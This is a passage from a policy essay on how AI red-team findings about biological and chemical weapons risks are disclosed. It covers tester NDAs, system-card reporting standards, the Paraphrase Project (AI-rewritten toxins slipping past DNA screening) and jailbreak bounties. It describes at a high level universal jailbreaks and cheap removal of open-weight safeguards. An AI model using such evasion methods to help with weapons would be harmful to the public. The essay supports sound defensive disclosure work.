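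A cautious tester can usually still report her conclusion. She can say that a model gave a workable answer about a dangerous virus without naming the virus or repeating the answer. She can also decide later to publish the details she withheld, for example after the developer has fixed the problem.

A contract can also keep harmless information secret. The agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty applied to every finding, so a participant apparently couldn't announce that she had found nothing. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since companies don't want outsiders to describe an unreleased product or publish a bypass that still works. But a company can write in its system card that outside experts tested the model, while an expert who thinks the card is misleading may be unable to say so. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic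 risks, but an outside virologist hired by the hour probably doesn't count as an employee.

Americans who receive a security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement called Standard Form 312, which still binds them after they leave their job. If they aren't sure whether information is classified, they must check with an authorised official before sharing it with someone who isn't cleared to receive it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the US classification system, explains in a booklet about the form that classified information remains classified even after a newspaper publishes it. A signer who confirms that the newspaper's report is accurate makes another unauthorised disclosure.

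The booklet was written with newspapers in mind, but its reasoning seems to apply to chatbots too. Suppose a retired army virologist knows a classified fact about a pathogen, and a model infers the same fact from published papers. If she marks the answer as correct, she confirms it to people who may have no clearance. Leaving only that answer blank wouldn't help much, because the developer could guess why she skipped it. She would have to decline the whole subject or ask the government for permission. Most academic virologists and chemists have no clearance, but people who have worked on biological or chemical defence often do, and developers value their experience.

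According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, tests the company's models for nuclear risks. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only general guidance and high-level measurements, so the company may never learn which of its model's answers were right. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

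### From the GPT-4 card to a reporting standard

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* printed prompts and answers on subjects such as hate speech, which OpenAI acknowledged it had picked to illustrate particular risks. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, however, found few specific examples in the card's three-page section on weapons. The section described the model's abilities in general terms, such as giving useful feedback on a user's plan for acquiring materials. It didn't report how many experts had asked about weapons, how many questions they had asked or how often the answers were right.

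Sarah Shoker, who worked on this part of the testing at OpenAI, said on Twitter that the goal was to inform good-faith readers "without informing bad actors". The testers Gaulkin contacted didn't disclose details of their tests either, but Lauren Kahn gave him her general impression. After about ten hours with the model, she found its detailed, procedural answers slightly new but not "that scary". Murgia reported in the *Financial Times* that Kahn was surprised by how detailed the instructions were. These accounts can both be true, but readers can't judge how worried to be without seeing the model's answers.

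John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, was pleased that a developer had devoted whole paragraphs to weapons. He warned that companies testing their own products can feel pressure to "shove things under the rug".

System cards have since become more detailed, though unevenly. To make them more consistent, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Its 28 criteria ask for information such as:

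- what danger the test is about, with an example question and answer
- how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to elicit its best performance
- how much the scores varied, and how human experts did on the same test
- what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it

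A report gets a full point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The score measures how well the developer described the test, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the criteria, but they gave each company a chance to object. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. Sixteen of these were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, and the other seven by none.

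Individual reports did worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would have disproved its conclusion.

Some of the missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model chooses a single answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was hardly concealment. Even so,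 readers had no way to see that o3 might be better at virology than o1 despite their equal scores on the easier version.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini, though, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

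The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail about its human tests than the GPT-4 card did. Anthropic disclosed the number of participants in its uplift study, the spread of the experts' grades, and the grades that would have indicated a higher risk. Readers can therefore see roughly what would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, but they can't read the graded answers.

STREAM's first version doesn't cover uplift studies or expert red teaming, which usually produce the most sensitive material. Extending it to red teaming could help someone in Relman's position. If developers had to report serious disagreements with their testers, the public might have learned from a system card that an expert thought the safeguards were insufficient, rather than from a newspaper that couldn't name the product.

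### Results that outsiders can't check

Much of the criticism of secret tests comes from people who suspect that the tests exaggerate the danger. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found little support for the claim that the chatbots of the time made a biological attack much more likely. They noted that in 2024 Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people took part, what expertise they had or whether the result was statistically significant. Readers couldn't tell whether Claude had helped people or the group using it had done better by chance.

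Peppin and co-authors also pointed out that three of the four studies they compared, including Anthropic's, had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so any error in its approach could have affected all three. Peppin and several of the others worked for companies that develop AI models, and may have had their own reasons to doubt the danger. Their conclusion about risk is out of date because models have improved greatly since 2024, but their complaint about missing methods doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

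Withholding results can also hide a danger. McCaslin and colleagues cite critics who found developers reporting only tests run with the safeguards on. Such tests can make a model look safe even if a user could later get past the safeguards. A low score may also mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. The researchers mention the drug company Merck, which for five years obscured evidence that its painkiller Vioxx could damage the heart. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but readers of a system card have to trust a company that profits if the model goes on sale.

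A developer can publish its method without the answers by reporting how it chose its experts, what they knew about the model, how they graded and how often they agreed. These details would not normally help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues show how it could also publish an example question. Their invented example blacks out the pathogen and every technical step but leaves the question's outline, its difficulty and the approximate length of each deleted part. Readers can still see that the test required a long technical answer and not just a remembered fact.

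Developers can also submit sensitive details for private review. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for leaving out such details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. The reviewer might state that the questions were relevant and that the testers had tried hard to elicit dangerous answers. Reed and colleagues recommend the same approach for elicitation methods that could help attackers or have commercial value.

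Private reviewers could also have helped with the dispute over Esvelt's transcripts. Google's biologists thought Gemini's answers were harmless, but no neutral party had publicly assessed the full set. Several reviewers could have read all the conversations, including those Esvelt withheld, and published a joint opinion without repeating any of the answers.

To judge such a statement, readers need to know who chose the reviewer, who paid her, whether she saw everything and whether she could have published a negative opinion. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and some already test models for the companies whose work they would review. SecureBio, for example, has worked for OpenAI, and two of its staff helped write STREAM.

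### When one reviewer can veto a passage

Private reviewers may also decide how much the public gets to see. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, described one review in the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Twist and Microsoft had written a report on how AI-designed proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, and they had several people review it for information hazards before publication.

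The reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending largely on how much risk each was willing to accept. Diggans found that the most cautious tended to have the most influence, because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were good weapons.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose five reviewers judge a passage independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to cut it. The chance that all five accept it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. If one objection is enough, the passage therefore has a 67 per cent chance of being lost, although each reviewer would probably have kept it. The result depends heavily on how many objections the authors require:

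| Objections needed to cut the passage | Chance that it goes |
|---|---|
| One | 67% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three (a majority) | 6% |

Adding reviewers makes the veto stricter. With ten of them, the chance of a cut rises to 89 per cent.

Real reviewers differ in how cautious they are. Suppose four of the five each have a 10 per cent chance of objecting and the fifth has a 60 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent, but the passage now has a 74 per cent chance of being cut. Without the fifth reviewer, the figure would be 34 per cent. Reviewers also aren't fully independent, because they read the same text and may talk to one another. If all five always agreed, the chance of a cut would be only 20 per cent, however many objections the authors required.

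The veto works like the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most worried person decides for the group. This can be sensible for a passage that might help someone make a weapon, because authors can restore a cut later but can't take back what they've published. It makes less sense for a description of how the testers graded answers, since cutting it makes the results harder to check and probably doesn't protect anyone. Diggans also warned that too much caution can slow research on countermeasures.

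Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, found it much easier to get outside experts to agree. The company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. It had also left millions of viral sequences out of its model's training data, which probably gave them less to argue about. Diggans's reviewers were reading about a way to get past an existing safeguard, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference in outcome.

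Diggans wanted reviewers to have a shared vocabulary for information hazards and a structured way to defend their judgements. A developer could apply this to a system card by asking anyone who wants a passage removed to name the misuse they fear and suggest wording that keeps the finding but removes the danger. If the reviewers still disagreed, a chair who had heard both arguments could decide, and the card could report how many passages the developer removed and why.

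## Can security's disclosure rules work for biological and chemical findings?

The report that divided James Diggans's reviewers came from the *Paraphrase Project*, in which Microsoft and a group of biosecurity specialists handled a biological finding much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They warned the affected companies privately, helped them develop a fix and published later. The project is probably the best test so far of whether coordinated disclosure can work outside software.

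### The Paraphrase Project

Laboratories usually order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its effect, but got past this software. They also wanted to know whether they could work quickly and quietly with the companies to fix any weakness.

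The researchers began with ricin, a poison from castor beans, and generated thousands of rewritten versions on a computer without making any of them. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* names two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, that agreed to run the versions through their screening. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* says four companies did. Both report that almost all the versions passed. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions and told The Tech that they went through "like a hot knife through butter".

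At the workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team adopted the methods that computer emergency teams use for a newly discovered flaw. Beal wanted to know whom they could safely tell. The team reasoned that they might as well tell anyone skilled enough to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy would keep little from them.

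In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that caught altered ricin might not catch anything else, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins, most already under export controls, and ten viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 rewritten versions.

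The team used software to estimate how realistic each version was and how closely its predicted structure matched the original. Versions that did well on both measures were the most likely to work, so screening most needed to catch them. Before the repair, some screening programs flagged hardly any of these versions. Afterwards, the programs caught all but a small fraction.

Nobody knows how many of the versions would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important check but that weapons treaties might rule them out. The team therefore measured how well one program catches what another rates as dangerous. This shows that the patch improved the software, but not how much danger it removed.

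In July 2024 the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the repair at the same time. The consortium is an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Diggans, its chair, recalled that members were grateful to hear of a problem that already had a solution. But until then, any member outside the project had been screening orders without knowing that its screening had the flaw.

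### Two years of deciding what to publish

Wittmann estimated that the team needed about a month to write its first paper and two months to expand it, then a year and a half to two years to decide what to publish. Government agencies, policy experts and biosecurity organisations gave contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, heard some people argue that nobody should ever share such information because an engineered virus could be catastrophic, and others insist that nobody could build defences without it. Alexanian had co-written the advice telling biosecurity students not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm.

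The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Microsoft says only that the journal's reviewers asked for sensitive details the team had withheld. Either way, the reviewers wanted some of the material that other advisers had urged the team to withhold.

The authors then asked what harm they feared from each piece of information, and whether publishing it would add much to what people could already do with free software. This allowed them to put back a lot of what they had left out of the preprint. They sorted the remaining material into three tiers:

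1. the rewritten protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught
3. the computer code

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation where Alexanian is technical lead, controls access to all three. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. A researcher gives her name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. If it refuses, she receives the reasons and can reply. IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

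*Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Horvitz believed this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This arrangement gives responsible scientists a working way to get the missing details, which officials never managed to provide for the bird flu papers. But IBBIS depends on money from the company whose data it guards, and its technical lead helped write the paper. Its committee also has to judge who is trustworthy, though Alexanian had doubted in earlier guidance that anyone could do so reliably.

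The team could reasonably keep the flaw quiet for so long partly because few people were looking for it. Diggans told WBHM that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, whereas computer networks face many attackers. Project Zero's reason for shortening its deadlines is therefore much weaker for DNA orders, at least for now.

The repair won't last forever. Alexanian expects that AI tools will eventually design harmful proteins that don't resemble natural ones, and Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months. The people who maintain the screening programs have begun to prepare. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium that has written data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent working group. The consortium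 has already had to respond to a second study, led by a group the paper calls BGU. According to the paper, a weakness in one screening program tends to appear in the others. One careless announcement could therefore expose most of the industry.

### Proposals for AI models

The Paraphrase team had a flaw in screening software, which is still software. For AI models, researchers have proposed changing the disclosure procedure itself.

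Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a single bad answer may not count as a flaw, because people expect models to make mistakes. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, which the developer would have to publish in detail. A user who found a flaw would send the developer her inputs and the model's outputs. If the developer rejected the report, she could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential evidence without making it public. The system would keep the reported examples and automatically test later versions of the model on them, because a problem that disappears from one version can return in the next.

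This is sensible for most flaws, but in a weapons finding the inputs and outputs are the hazard, so an archive that keeps every example for retesting would become a collection of dangerous answers. The panel would be more useful, because it could settle disputes like the one over Kevin Esvelt's transcripts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk to testers, observing that most companies' terms of service forbid the sort of questions a safety researcher needs to ask. It proposes two *safe harbours*, which are promises or rules that protect good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, which would normally require them to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical one, the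 company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. A university or non-profit could also vouch for researchers in advance.

They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They thought fear of reprisals led some researchers to study milder problems or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal discussions among people who had done such research, so it can't show how many others had given up.

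A company's promise would protect a researcher from a lawsuit by the company but not from prosecution, so it wouldn't help a British tester who had kept a dangerous log without a reasonable excuse. Longpre and colleagues also objected that Anthropic and Meta reserved the "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. This is a particular worry for a virologist testing a model for weapons knowledge, because her questions look like an attacker's.

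In 2025 a larger group, of 34 authors, returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise its recommendations in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers, wider bounties and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass each report to everyone affected, including other developers, because a method that defeats one model often defeats similar ones. It would inform the public after a delay, which it could extend for sensitive flaws.

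Developers have adopted parts of these schemes. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. At that time, Anthropic's and Meta's protections covered only conventional security research. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were running continuous bounty programmes for biology. Anthropic had also begun accepting reports of jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Neither company's published bounty rules mention an outside panel or a coordination centre.

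### Bounties for biology

Both programmes look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Each company supplies the questions and grades the answers. OpenAI's first biology bounty, in July 2025, offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got answers to ten biological and chemical questions (OpenAI, *Bio bug bounty*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in July 2026 and made the programme permanent. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for the round launched in April 2026, has the clearest account of OpenAI's confidentiality terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the current rules for Claude.

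| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants whom OpenAI approves; in April it also invited biology testers it already trusted | Applicants whom Anthropic approves, through the bounty platform HackerOne |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Confidentiality | A non-disclosure agreement; in the April round it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications | A non-disclosure agreement; participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it |
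| After a repair | The April terms give no date when secrecy ends | Participants still need permission to describe the jailbreak |
| Publication | No commitment to publish results | Anthropic may publish what participants submit |

The companies pay for findings, as the security profession does, but require the secrecy expected in biology. In an ordinary bug bounty, a researcher can often describe the flaw after the vendor has fixed it, which helps her reputation. Anthropic's participants can say only that they took part. The money has to make up for the lost credit, which may be one reason Anthropic's top reward has risen from $15,000 in an earlier programme.

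Outsiders receive aggregate figures about these tests. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking an early version of its safeguard, and that none found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a later public challenge had 339 participants and awarded $55,000 to four teams, one of which passed every level with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne sells such programmes, but this result was unfavourable to its client, Anthropic. These figures give readers a rough idea of how much effort the safeguard can withstand, without helping anyone repeat the attack.

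The bounties make little use of what biologists know. Someone can win without understanding the answers, because the company wrote the questions and does the grading. Outsiders therefore make fewer biological judgements, but the programmes test only whether the model's safeguards can be bypassed, not what dangerous knowledge they protect. If a virologist discovers that an innocent-looking question about vaccines gets the model to give one piece of dangerous advice, she has found something important. But she might receive a small award or nothing, because it isn't a universal jailbreak.

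### What can anyone repair?

Coordinated disclosure works well for software when someone is responsible for the flaw, a patch can reach users, outsiders can check the claim safely, and the danger falls as people install the patch. The table shows whether these conditions hold for a *hosted model*, which runs on the developer's computers; a model with publicly downloadable *weights*, the numbers that make it work; and a gap in DNA screening.

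| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights | Gap in DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is someone responsible? | Yes, the developer | The developer can repair only later releases | Yes, but responsibility is spread over many companies |
| Can a repair reach users? | Yes, at once, unless older versions stay available | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Only companies that screen and update |
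| Can outsiders check safely? | They can check the safeguard until the model changes, but not whether the advice works | They can check the model at any time, but not whether the advice works | They can check the software, but not whether the protein is toxic |
| Does the danger fall? | Yes, but saved answers remain | Very little | Yes, until design tools improve |

A developer can repair a hosted model faster than most companies can repair software, because users don't have to install anything. But it has to repair every version it still offers, including older ones like the Claude model that answered The New York Times' questions about a crop disease. Known flaws in older models should still be fixed, even if those models may often be less dangerous. Bounties can also stop covering older models. OpenAI stopped accepting attacks on GPT-5.5 in its biology programme after 27 July 2026. If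 customers keep using a model after its bounty closes, nobody has the same incentive to report its flaws.

Cattell and colleagues identify another problem with hosted models. Users often can't tell which version they are using, and they can't reproduce a flaw once the developer has changed the model. A software researcher can keep an old copy of a program to show that her report was right, but a virologist who tested a hosted model has only her log, and the developer can reply that the model no longer produces the output she reported. If the developer blocked only one wording, another may still work, and the virologist may have lost the access she would need to find out.

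When a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders can always repeat the test, but so can attackers, and the developer can do little to stop them. Steph Guerra of RAND reported in October 2026 that her team had tested several such models, found them nearly as capable as the leading hosted ones, and removed their safeguards easily and cheaply. Reporting a dangerous answer after release may improve the next version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it. Coordinated disclosure should therefore happen before release, when the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

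The Paraphrase team could repair the DNA screening gap because the companies wanted to screen their orders, but not all companies do. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, noted that no country then required screening by law. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers must screen orders before the risk falls much, and adds that this works only if attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen.

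A public biosecurity warning should therefore differ from a software advisory, which names the affected versions. Naming the DNA companies that hadn't installed a patch would show an attacker which ones to order from. Suppose eight suppliers out of ten have good screening. An attacker who picks one at random has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it and risks an investigation if he picks wrongly. A published list of the other two would raise his chance to 100 per cent.

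In all three cases, patching is more limited than it is for ordinary software. Bad advice about a virus could eventually harm people, who would have no equivalent of a patch until someone developed a vaccine or a drug. Repairing the model also doesn't erase answers that users have already saved.

Chemical findings may also have no vendor who can fix the problem, as when Sean Ekins's team generated its list of possible poisons. If a chemist gets a similar list from a hosted model, the developer can at least block such requests. But there is no single supplier to warn about the molecules themselves, because a poison may have many possible ingredients with ordinary uses. Suppliers could watch for suspicious combinations of orders, but they would need to know what to look for, and telling them would spread the information further.

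### Who should hold the details, and for how long?

A publication deadline gives a developer a reason to act, and Project Zero's record is good evidence that it works for software. With weapons knowledge, however, if the developer misses the deadline and the virologist publishes a working method, the public bears the risk rather than the developer. The developer also knows that a responsible virologist probably wouldn't publish, so it may feel little pressure to act.

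She could instead publish only that she had reported a serious problem, which model had it, and whether the developer had fixed it. This would embarrass the company without giving anyone instructions. It could still attract attackers to a model with an unfixed flaw, so the statement might have to be vague about the subject. The developer of a hosted model can avoid this risk altogether by taking the model offline or restricting access to it. If the weights have been released, the developer can't repair the existing copies, whatever the deadline.

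A disclosure deadline could have done both harm and good in the Paraphrase Project. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the team's first report to 27 October 2023. An ordinary 90-day limit would have expired in late January 2024, more than five months before the consortium's members learned of the flaw. Publication in January would have surprised everyone except the major platforms, which already had their first patch. But the deadline might also have persuaded the team to warn the smaller companies sooner.

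Indefinite secrecy protects against mistakes about what is safe to publish. It is also easier to defend for AI models than for ordinary software, because an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model. But that company then needs to know about the jailbreak, and a tester bound by Anthropic's terms can't share it without permission. Outsiders also can't find out whether the developer tried to fix the problem, how quickly it acted, or whether the repair worked.

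An intermediary could pass the warning on and check the repair without publishing anything. IBBIS does part of this job for the Paraphrase data, and the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do it for AI flaws more generally. But if all testers sent their worst findings to one organisation, a single thief or dishonest employee could take them all. Security agencies with far larger budgets have failed to prevent such thefts. The intermediary can reduce this risk by leaving the hazardous text with the developer and keeping only a record of the model, the date, the type of problem and the people it has warned. It would then have to inspect the evidence on the developer's premises, which is slower and gives the developer more control.

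A mixed arrangement is probably best for a hosted model. Suppose a virologist finds that a model will help with a dangerous procedure. She tells the developer and the intermediary on the same day, and the intermediary warns other developers whose models may have the same flaw. After 90 days, the intermediary checks every version still available and publishes a short statement of whether the problem remains. The method stays secret, but every year or two someone reviews whether it should, as IBBIS can for its data. The virologist remains free to say she disagrees with the statement.

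Using an intermediary would require the developer to give up some control, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's current bounty terms don't allow it. It would also require people outside the company who understand both the biology and the model, and there aren't many of them. If a model's weights are already public, the developer can no longer change the copies that people have, so the intermediary's most useful contacts would be DNA suppliers and health agencies.
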